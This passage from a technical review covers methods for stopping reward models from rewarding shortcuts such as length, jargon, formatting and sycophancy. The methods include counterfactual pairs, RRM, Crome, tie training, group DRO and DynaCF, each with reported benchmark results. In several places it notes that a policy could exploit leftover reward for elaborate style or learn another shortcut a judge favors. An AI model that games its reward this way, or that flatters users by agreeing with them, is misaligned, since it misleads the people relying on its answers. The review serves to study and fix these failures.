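Developers can also write new pairs in which the feature does not help. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features they had measured. They searched the Skywork training data for pairs in which neither response had the feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, keeping the chosen response as the winner. They retrained their four reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary conversations.

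Average miscalibration, the rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The changes for individual features varied a lot:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) | −11.0 to +18.7 |
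| Structure | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models chose flattering responses less often than people did, and structured responses about equally often. Training against these features therefore moved the models further from human preferences. This is plausible, because the models chose both kinds of response less often after retraining. But with only 100 test pairs per feature, the two increases and the small improvement for length could all be due to chance.

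The labels make overcorrection likely, whatever caused these results. The response with the added feature loses in every new pair, so the training loss keeps falling as the penalty for the feature grows. Before using this method, a developer should compare the reward model's preferences with people's, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, and then train only against features the model overvalues.

Training against length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well as training against each separately. With 500 pairs for each feature, the models' preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Their preference for longer responses fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, dropped by about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained no policies, and they report each fix's effect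 only on the features it targeted and on RewardBench, so a model that stopped rewarding vagueness and began rewarding lists could have passed their tests.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) separate length from content. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer, then used GPT-4o-mini to write versions of the responses with the same content but a different length, and versions with the same length but different content.

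They used the first kind of rewrite to test for length bias. If giving a response the same length as its rival usually reversed a reward model's choice, they counted the pair as length-biased. They classified 47% of pairs this way and built two kinds of training example from them. In about 199,000 examples, a response that had won when it was longer now lost at equal length. In about 214,000, a response beat a degraded version of itself of the same length. The labels in the first group come from the reward model's own reversed choices, not from people. Some of these labels may be wrong, because shortening a response can also remove useful details, and that loss may have reversed the choice.

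Kim and colleagues tested the retrained model on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, in which people had preferred the much shorter response. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, but guessing would score 50%. The retrained model also scored close to chance on all four parts of RewardBench, between 49% and 53%, although it had scored 71.8% on ordinary chat before retraining. Kim and colleagues interpret the Chatbot Arena result as robustness to length. Together, the figures suggest instead that the model lost its preference for length and learned almost nothing to replace it.

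Kim and colleagues got better results when they used the reward models to train policies with PPO. A judge compared the policies' answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat, and a statistical correction estimated how often the policies would have won at equal length. Training on the repaired reward model instead of the original raised this length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and cut the average answer from 2,048 to 1,118 characters. Shorter answers alone can't explain the gain, since a policy trained with ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality, wrote even shorter answers and won 12.2%. Perhaps the repaired model distinguishes qualities that matter in these answers but not in the benchmarks. The policy could also have learned another shortcut that the judge favors, since Kim and colleagues measured only length.

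### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Counterfactual pairs only cover features that someone has named. *RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) proposed a way to weaken many shortcuts at once without naming any. Later studies have used this method as a baseline.

The method is based on a causal graph with two routes from a pair of responses to the annotator's choice. One route goes through a signal $S$, which represents how well each response meets the request and depends on both the prompt and the responses. The other goes through an artifact $A$, which depends only on the responses, such as their length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. A reward model should use only the first route. We cannot always tell from ordinary preference data which route a model uses, because both responses in every pair address the prompt.

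RRM separates the two routes by moving responses between prompts. For each prompt, it borrows the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts picked at random. Together with the prompt's own two responses, that makes six responses and 15 possible pairs:

- One is the original pair, with its original label.
- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own responses competes with a borrowed one and wins. This holds even for the response that annotators rejected, since a weak answer to the question usually beats an answer to a different question.
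- In six pairs, both responses come from other prompts, and the label is a tie.

In the data that Liu and colleagues used, the chosen response was longer in about 60% of pairs. In the eight new pairs with a winner, both the winner and the loser are equally likely to have been chosen or rejected originally, so length does not predict which one wins. Across the original and new pairs that have a winner, the longer response therefore wins about 51% of the time. The same dilution applies to every other feature that a response keeps when it moves to a new pair, and the method discards no data.

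Most of the new pairs are so easy that a reward model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues scored half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. But the dataset still includes the original pairs with their original labels, so a reward model could still learn to favor long answers whenever both answers are on topic.

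On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57%. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that such artifacts affect mathematics and code less, and that developers could check answers in those areas without a reward model.

They also used the reward models to pick the winning response in each pair, then trained policies on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favor the winners without running reinforcement learning. Replacing the ordinary reward model with RRM raised the policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 from 33.46% to 52.49%. The uncorrected win rate rose only from 41.07% to 43.31%, but the new policy's answers were 29% shorter, and judges tend to favor long ones.

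Much of this improvement comes from correcting length bias. A policy trained with ODIN reached a win rate of 48.29%, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the gain. The tied pairs contributed little, since the win rate was still 51.73% without them. Apart from length, Liu and colleagues tested only one artifact, which they planted by starting 10% of the chosen responses with "Sure, here is the response:". Best-of-N sampling selected responses with this phrase less often with RRM than with the ordinary reward model. Liu and colleagues did not test for lists, bold type or sycophancy, although a later section on weight averaging covers a keyword test that included RRM.

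**Sycophancy.** An artifact in RRM's graph must be visible in the responses alone. Some flattery qualifies, because "What a brilliant question!" is flattery under any prompt, but agreement with the user doesn't, because recognizing it requires knowing what the user said in the prompt.

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, one response agrees, and the other says the capital is Canberra. If RRM moves both responses to a prompt about baking bread, it labels them a tie. But neither response agrees or disagrees with anything in that prompt, so the reward model learns nothing about agreement from the tie. When RRM keeps the two responses with their own prompt and compares them with answers about bread, it labels both of them as better. Only the original pair compares agreement with disagreement, and if the annotator preferred the response that agreed, RRM keeps that label.

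In the graph, agreement is part of the signal $S$, which RRM treats as quality. The method might even strengthen sycophancy, because if most responses in a dataset agree with their users, a response that agrees will usually beat a borrowed one that takes no position on the user's claim.

Repairing sycophancy would require editing the prompt rather than the answers. A developer could change or remove the user's stated opinion while keeping both answers and the label that favors the correct one. The training data would then favor the same answer whether or not the user agreed with it. Fein and colleagues tested reward models with prompts of this kind, and the same method could produce training data.

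### Pairs that vary quality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also avoid naming shortcuts, but they start from what makes an answer good. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify the attributes that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one attribute, changing as little else as possible. The better version in each pair becomes the preferred answer.

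Used alone, these pairs could create a shortcut. An answer that gains clarity may also get longer, and the reward model could learn to prefer length instead. Crome therefore reuses the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so the difference in clarity no longer matters, but the answers still differ in length, and the reward model has to ignore that difference to predict a tie.

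Crome adds a separate term to the training loss for ties. With $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ as the difference between the two scores, the loss for one tied pair is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is smallest when $\Delta = 0$ and grows as $\Delta$ moves away from zero in either direction, so a tie penalizes a reversed shortcut as much as the original one. This makes overcorrection less likely than with pairs in which the response with the feature is always rejected.

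Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM and an ordinary reward model, training all three from Gemma 2 9B. When the models compared two responses directly, Crome averaged 87.84% on RewardBench, compared with 82.54% for RRM and 81.22% for the ordinary model. Crome's largest gains over RRM were in safety and reasoning. When the models scored each response separately, as in the Bradley-Terry setup, Crome's lead over RRM shrank to two points, and Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.83% against 69.15%).

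Part of Crome's lead over RRM probably comes from the knowledge of the language model that wrote the pairs, which was Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote them instead, the lead fell from 5.3 points to 2.6.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome on reWordBench, which changes benchmark items without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. Because Crome targets no particular shortcut, all 23 count as untargeted features. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to its accuracy on the unchanged items, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of Crome's lead on the changed items therefore comes from higher accuracy in general, and it is only slightly more robust.

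Ties mattered more for Crome than for RRM. Crome did worst on both benchmarks without any ties. Ties with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while ties between the chosen response and a rejected response rewritten to match its content worked best on reWordBench.

Srivastava and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling but trained no policies. With 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection to RRM's 45% of the time and RRM's to Crome's 22% of the time, with the rest tied. With four responses, the figures were 28% and 14%. Crome's advantage stayed at about two to one with more responses to choose from, which is encouraging for this mild form of optimization. They did not use matched pairs to check whether Crome favors length, lists or agreement. Crome's ties with unrelated questions have the same gap on agreement as RRM, because a response no longer agrees with the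 user once the user's claim is gone.

### Why ties work

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why balancing a feature is not enough and what ties add. It studies DPO with a policy whose scores are weighted sums of features. The results also apply to a reward model whose scores are weighted sums of features, because it has the same kind of loss.

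Take one feature that reflects quality, $c$, and one shortcut, $s$. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average differences in these features between the chosen and rejected responses. Let $\Sigma_{cc}$, $\Sigma_{ss}$ and $\Sigma_{cs}$ be the averages of the squared differences and of their product. When score differences are small, the weight that training gives to the shortcut is approximately

$$\theta_s \approx \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

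The first term in the numerator is the direct bias, which exists when chosen responses have more of the shortcut on average. The second, which Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage, exists whenever the shortcut is correlated with the quality feature across pairs, even if the shortcut is balanced.

Subsampling sets $\mu_s$ to zero but leaves the second term unchanged. In the example with length and lists, using lists in place of the quality feature, balancing gives $\mu_s = 0$, $\mu_c = 0.37$ and $\Sigma_{cs} = -0.23$, so the formula predicts a reward of 0.18 points for length. The exact figure was 0.21. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not help, because none of these averages depends on the size of the dataset.

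A tie for this purpose is a pair with the same quality features and different shortcuts, and a coin flip decides which response gets the winning label. Over many ties, the shortcut wins as often as it loses, so ties add nothing to the numerator's direct bias. They do add to $\Sigma_{ss}$, which makes the weight smaller. Moya and colleagues prove that if a fraction $\alpha$ of the training pairs are ordinary pairs and the rest are ties, the shortcut's weight shrinks to at most

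$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its former size. Here $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how much the shortcut varies within ordinary pairs and within ties, and the formula assumes that all shortcut features vary equally. If a quarter of the data are ties, and the shortcut's variance is five times as large in them, at most 37.5% of the weight remains. In the example with 1,000 pairs, adding 1,000 ties that differ only in length reduces the reward for length from 1.06 points to 0.45. The reward for lists also falls, from 0.84 to 0.64, so the reward model doesn't compensate by relying more on lists.

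As developers add ties, the feature's weight approaches zero without reaching it. The theory assumes people do not care about the feature at all, so too many ties could overcorrect for a partly informative feature like length.

To test ties on a language model, Moya and colleagues had it choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while other attributes, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, merely tracked quality in the training data. Accuracy depended on what these other attributes did in the test:

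| Other attributes in the test | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Track quality, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Mostly stop tracking quality | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Track quality in reverse | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Ties clearly helped, without hurting performance on data like the training set. But a model that ignored the other attributes should score about the same in all three tests, so the model probably still depends on them somewhat.

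### Choosing which ties to use

Training on ties takes computing time, and many ties are useless because the model already gives both responses the same score. The tie loss is then at its minimum, so training on those ties changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to select a small number of ties from a large pool.

The method first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then calculates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut. This calculation requires the gradient of each tie and an estimate of the loss function's curvature, which takes a lot of compute for a language model. A rule that takes much less compute is to score both responses in every tie and keep the ties with the largest score differences. Under a simplified statistical model of the ties, this is the best rule that uses only the scores.

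The rule that needs less computation did about as well as the full calculation. In a new version of the hotel task with the correlations reversed, Llama 3.2 1B reached 92.1% accuracy with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. A second task used pairs of safe and unsafe answers in which the safe answer always won and usually contained more blue diamond emojis. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer stripped of its emojis. When the emojis favored the unsafe answer in the test, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones.

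A model can score well on a reversed test, though, either because it ignores the emojis or because it has learned to prefer answers with fewer of them. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore adds a clean test, in which the shortcut is present but unrelated to quality. Following the shortcut in either direction lowers accuracy on this test. In a simulation with a linear model, 100 selected ties raised clean-test accuracy from 71.0% to 80.2%, compared with 77.1% for 100 random ties. This is good evidence that the selected ties removed the shortcut rather than reversing it. Using the whole pool of 500 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 86.0% to 84.2%, since the shortcut had been helping there. Developers who test a repair on reversed data should also run a clean test.

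Both studies of ties used DPO to train policies, but they tested which of two given responses the policy favored, not what it wrote. Neither study measured shortcuts that the ties did not target.

The selection rule may also be risky outside such controlled tasks. The researchers built their ties by swapping hotel attributes or deleting emojis, so they knew the two responses were equally good. In natural data, a large score difference between two supposedly equal responses may come from a shortcut or from a real difference in quality that the labeller missed. Choosing the pairs with the largest differences would collect both kinds, and training on the second kind would teach the reward model to ignore quality.

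The answers in a natural tie also differ in more than their shortcuts. One may be more accurate and the other easier to read, and picking the preferred answer at random teaches the model to give less weight to both qualities. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that tied pairs hurt ordinary DPO in translation and summarization, and this may be part of the reason. They avoided the damage by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with either of two older models that treat a tie as a third possible outcome with its own probability.

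Someone also has to decide that two responses are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post that presents the first of the two papers on ties, points out that developers can't observe quality directly and have only a careful judgement and a quick one, both imperfect. The respondent agrees that ties chosen by careful judgement can't correct the errors in that judgement, but says they can still reduce reliance on features that mislead only the quick judgement. For example, if confident wording sways careful reviewers, they will not call a confident answer and an equally good hedged answer a tie, and the reward model will keep scoring confident answers higher.

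## Training for the worst group of examples

Unlike subsampling, group-robust training keeps every pair and changes only how much each one counts. The standard method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), comes from research on classifiers. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use it with large neural networks.

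### Sorting pairs into groups

To stop a classifier from using a shortcut, a developer groups the training examples by their correct label and by whether the shortcut is present. In a preference pair, the label is the annotator's choice of winner, so a length shortcut creates two groups: pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports accuracy separately for these groups and points out that ranking purely by length would score 100% on the first group. It would score 0% on the second. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, such a model would be 70% accurate overall, and the problem would be visible only in the separate figures.

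A short script can sort pairs by length, lists or bold type, with an extra group for pairs whose responses don't differ on that feature. Sorting by agreement with the user takes more work, because a person or a language model has to compare each response with the user's opinion. As in subsampling, each added feature multiplies the number of groups.

### The objective and the weight update

Write $\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$ for the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the pairs in group $g$. Ordinary training minimizes the average over all pairs, so the largest groups count most. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

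$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\, \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

The weights $q_g$ cannot be negative and add up to one. The two expressions are equal because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable, however, since a different group may be worst a moment later. The algorithm therefore moves the weights gradually:

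1. Calculate each group's current loss.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\mathcal{L}_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g \mathcal{L}_g$.

Suppose the pairs with a longer chosen response have a loss of 0.4, and those with a shorter one have a loss of 0.9. Both groups start with a weight of 0.5, and the step size is 1. The new weight of the harder group is

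$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.9}}{0.5\,e^{0.4} + 0.5\,e^{0.9}} = \frac{2.46}{1.49 + 2.46} \approx 0.62$$

If the losses stayed the same, the harder group's weight would reach 0.73 after the second update and 0.99 after the tenth. Normally the extra weight lowers that group's loss, and the weights settle once the losses are equal. Real runs also use smaller steps. With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves the weight only from 0.50 to 0.51.

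The weights don't settle if the harder group cannot improve. In the speech models trained in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026), group DRO put all the weight on the hardest group unless the training objective penalized concentrating it. Preference data could cause the same problem. If annotators chose almost at random in one group, a reward model can't get its loss on that group much below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ except by memorizing the choices. Group DRO would keep adding weight to these pairs, even though the model can learn almost nothing useful from them.

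### What the objective does to a length shortcut

Group DRO trains a reward model that can detect only length to ignore it, even if the longer response won 70% of the time. Rewarding longer responses would raise the loss on pairs where the shorter one won, and penalizing them would raise the loss on the rest, so the largest group loss is smallest when length has no effect on the reward.

When a reward model detects more than one feature, as real ones do, the result depends on which groups are chosen. For a reward model that uses length and lists, ordinary training on the same 1,000 pairs gave 1.06 points for being longer and 0.84 for having more lists, and subsampling to balance length reduced the reward for length to 0.21. Group DRO with two length groups gives nearly the same result, with group weights of 50.3% and 49.7%, a reward of 0.22 for length and an unchanged 0.84 for lists. Some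 reward for length remains because lists predict the winner less well when the chosen response is longer. A model that rewards lists therefore has a higher loss on those pairs, and a small reward for length evens out the losses between the two groups.

With four groups defined by length and lists, group DRO would reduce the rewards for both features to zero. The rarest group, in which the shorter response with fewer lists won, has only 60 pairs, but the objective gives its loss the same importance as the loss on the 400 pairs in the largest group. Removing both rewards would be correct if length and lists never reflected quality, but it overcorrects when they are partly informative, and group DRO cannot distinguish the two cases.

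Simple balancing has already caused such harm. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which balancing the data by length weakened the link between reward and length. But the balancing also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favor the longer answer. Developers should therefore check accuracy on such prompts separately after any reweighting by length.

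### What classifiers gained from it

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the classifier judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in the test data:

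| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Group DRO did little for CelebA and MultiNLI when training ran to convergence. By then, the classifiers had memorized nearly every training example, including the rare ones, so all the group losses were close to zero and changing their weights made almost no difference. Early stopping prevented this, and in the two image tasks, so did a much stronger penalty on large parameters. Neither form of regularization helped without group DRO, and in both image tasks they made ordinary training worse on rare groups, because a model that can't memorize everything fails on the rare examples first. With early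 stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only one to three percentage points below that of ordinary training.

Reward models may already meet this condition. Developers usually train them for only one or two passes through the data, which resembles early stopping, the form of regularization that Sagawa and colleagues found worked for their language model. Singhal and colleagues' reward model never reached high confidence on most of its training pairs, so its losses on them stayed far from zero.

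Instead of changing group weights during training, as group DRO does, a developer could give every group the same total weight from the start. Sagawa and colleagues found that equal weighting did nearly as well on the two image tasks, with 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, it reached only 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training.

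In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on these three tasks and a fourth, detecting toxic comments. They tuned each method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. Worst-group accuracy averaged 80.5% for group DRO, 78.8% for subsampling every group to the size of the smallest, and 73.5% for ordinary training. Subsampling reached its best model about seven times faster.

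Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the next-best method scored 69.6%. On the other three tasks, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut helps with only a small proportion of examples. If they are right, balancing should work about as well as group DRO for length, since the two responses in a preference pair nearly always differ in length. Group DRO would be more likely to have an advantage with a rare feature, such as a stock opening phrase.

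Group labels helped most in choosing between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, the final worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. A developer who can label only a few thousand pairs for agreement should therefore label the validation set first.

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested group DRO under much harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They compared five methods of correcting image classifiers that had already learned a shortcut. In most of their datasets, each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. Group DRO raised the average accuracy across groups in all nine versions of the datasets, by 0.3 to 17.3 points. Retraining only the classifier's last layer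 on balanced data did better than group DRO in four of the nine versions. A method that added edited images to the training data, much like the counterfactual pairs in the previous section, did better than group DRO in eight.

Improving results for rare groups sometimes worsened them for common ones, and in one dataset the worst group's accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. The setup put group DRO at a disadvantage, because most of the classifiers had already memorized their training images and the group losses started near zero. Developers who fine-tune a finished reward model on the pairs it was trained on could face this problem too. They would do better to use new pairs or start again from the original language model.

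Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the groups automatically by clustering explanations of the classifier's decisions. This worked well when the shortcut was background brightness but failed completely when it was gender. Sycophancy is probably more like gender than brightness, since it is also a complex feature.

### Other aims that share the name

In preference learning, "robust" also refers to two aims other than robustness across shortcut groups. The methods use similar mathematics but protect against different failures.

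**Annotator groups.** *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to serve groups of people with different preferences. The method is abbreviated GRPO, as is an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. It applies the weight update above to DPO and a similar method, so it trains policies, not reward models. Each step samples one group and scales that group's loss to compensate for its size.

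The method was tested on survey questions, using the most popular answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Training put more weight on the two countries whose answers the model predicted worst, and this improved accuracy for the country where it was lowest. In simulations with two groups of equal size, weighting by size had no effect, but group DRO still helped because one group was harder to learn. The main advantage of group DRO over balancing is that it can help when groups differ in difficulty, even if they are the same size.

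The method doesn't address shortcuts when the groups are countries. If annotators in all five countries favor long answers, shifting weight between countries won't remove that preference. Ramesh and colleagues also include the country in the prompt, so the policy can learn a different answer for each country. If the groups were instead defined by a shortcut, such as whether the chosen response is shorter, including the group in the prompt would reveal the label. The algorithm could train on such groups if the developer left the group out of the prompt.

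**Nearby distributions.** Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use no groups at all. They train the reward model for the worst case among all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the training data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}$:

$$\min_r \; \max_{\mathcal{D}:\, d(\mathcal{D},\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}) \le \rho} \; -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

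In practice, they reweight the pairs in each training batch. They measure distance by total variation, so the worst case moves a share $\rho$ of the total weight from the easiest pairs to the hardest one. In a batch of ten pairs with $\rho = 0.2$, the two easiest pairs would lose all their weight, and the weight of the hardest would rise from 0.1 to 0.3.

This could weaken a shortcut that nobody has named, since pairs that contradict the shortcut tend to have high losses. But mislabelled pairs have high losses too, and the method can't tell them apart. The results suggest that this matters. They come from a reward model built on Gemma 2B, trained on 400,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench:

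| Radius $\rho$ | Average accuracy | Difficult chat questions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 45.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 44.3% | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 33.5% | 52.1% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 32.3% | 44.7% |

Average accuracy peaks at a radius of 0.2, but the gain of 0.6 points is about as large as the standard error and comes mostly from reasoning. Accuracy falls on difficult chat questions, the category where RRM, which borrows responses from other prompts, gained the most. If training for the worst group were removing shortcuts, accuracy on these questions would be more likely to rise than fall.

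Mandal and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, and these did best at a radius of 0.1. On RewardBench, a single run scored 52.3%, compared with 48.7% for ordinary PPO. However, the test measured which of two given responses was more probable under the policy, so it can't show whether the policy's own answers became longer or more flattering.

### The missing test on reward models

No published study appears to have trained a reward model with group DRO on groups defined by length, formatting or sycophancy. The case for using it against these shortcuts is therefore based on results from classifiers and on the mathematics of the method.

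The closest related work varies the reward model instead of the weights. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) trains five reward models on subsets of the same data in which the longer response wins 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, then trains a policy against the worst case among the five. The reward models should differ in how much they reward length, so an answer that scores well only because it is long should do badly under at least one of them.

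Group DRO works with language models of the relevant size. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that group DRO lowered the loss of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a structured prediction task, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A modified version, which gives extra weight only to groups with unusually high losses and caps that extra weight, had a loss 34.4% lower than standard group DRO's on average. But a lower loss in every group doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

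Testing this directly on reward models would take fairly few resources. Researchers could train one reward model with group DRO on length groups and another on length-balanced data, then compare them on matched pairs for length, lists and agreement. Including lists and agreement matters, even though the training targets only length, because a reward model that stops using length could rely more on another shortcut. Until someone runs this test, balancing is the better default because it did about as well as group DRO on most classifier tasks and has fewer settings to tune. Group DRO is worth trying if one group's loss stays much higher after balancing and that group's labels look reliable.

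### Reducing the weight of suspicious pairs

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reweights preference pairs to remove shortcuts from reward models, but it doesn't use groups. It reduces the weight of a pair when the reward model's judgement of it depends on surface features. The aim is to downweight pairs that encourage a shortcut, whereas group DRO would increase the weight of pairs that contradict it.

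Before training, fixed rules create several edited versions of each chosen response. The rules remove formatting, cut repetition and filler, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and shorten the response if it is much longer than the rejected response. Separate rules for mathematics and code preserve numbers and working code. An edited version must share at least 55% of its words or word pieces with the original, or 75% for code and 85% for mathematics.

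During training, the current reward model scores the edited versions. Let $m_i$ be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one in pair $i$, and let $m_{i,k}$ be its lead after edit $k$, out of $K_i$ edits. The sensitivity score and the weight are

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i} \big|m_i - m_{i,k}\big| + \frac{\mu}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i} \mathbb{1}\big[m_{i,k} < 0\big], \qquad w_i = \max\big(0.1,\; 1 - \gamma s_i\big)$$

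The first term is the average change in the lead. The second adds a penalty, set by $\mu$, for each edit that makes the chosen response score below the rejected one. If the chosen response leads by 1.2 points before editing, 0.9 without its bold type and 0.7 after shortening, the average change is 0.4. With $\gamma = 1$, as in the main experiments, the pair's weight is 0.6. This weight multiplies the pair's ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and never falls below 0.1, so no pair is dropped.

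Liu and colleagues trained reward models from two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They tested the models on *RM-Bench*, where the more elaborate response is correct in the easy set and wrong in the hard set.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 41.3% | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 49.8% | 40.5 |
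| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 36.0 |

DynaCF raises hard-set scores substantially while barely lowering easy-set scores. But most of the gap between the two sets remains, and a reward model that ignored style would score about the same on both. The smaller model with DynaCF does about as well on the hard set as the larger one without it. Gains on other benchmarks are smaller. On *RewardBench 2*, the smaller model improves from 63.5% to 66.1% and the larger one from 67.9% to 68.0%.

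The timing of the scores made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues calculated them once, before training, the smaller model's hard-set accuracy was 38.5%, below the 41.3% of ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its scores reduce the weight of the wrong pairs. Calculating the scores once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and more frequent updates steadily raised accuracy, up to 50.0% with the full method. The full method increases training computation by about 12%. Using the edited responses as extra training pairs gave slightly worse results than using them only to set the weights.

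The formula has three weaknesses. First, an edited response can lose nearly half its words and still pass the 55% check for ordinary text, so a change in score may reflect lost content instead of a shortcut. Second, the sensitivity score depends on the scale of the rewards, so a reward model with larger gaps between its scores will give more pairs the minimum weight. Third, the penalty applies whenever the edited response scores lower than the other response in the pair, even if the original did too. The method can therefore reduce the weight of pairs that the model already ranks wrongly, including those in which the preferred answer is short and plain. Group DRO would give these pairs more weight, because they are the best evidence against the shortcut.

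Liu and colleagues compared DynaCF with ordinary training and public reward models, but not with balancing or group DRO, so their results don't show whether its more complicated weights are necessary. They also didn't train any policies. The remaining gap between the easy and hard sets suggests that an elaborate style still earns extra reward, which a policy could exploit.

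## Penalizing dependence on the shortcut during training

Reweighting changes how much each training pair counts, but the reward model can still use any shortcut that lowers the loss. Invariance methods make the shortcut itself costly by adding a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

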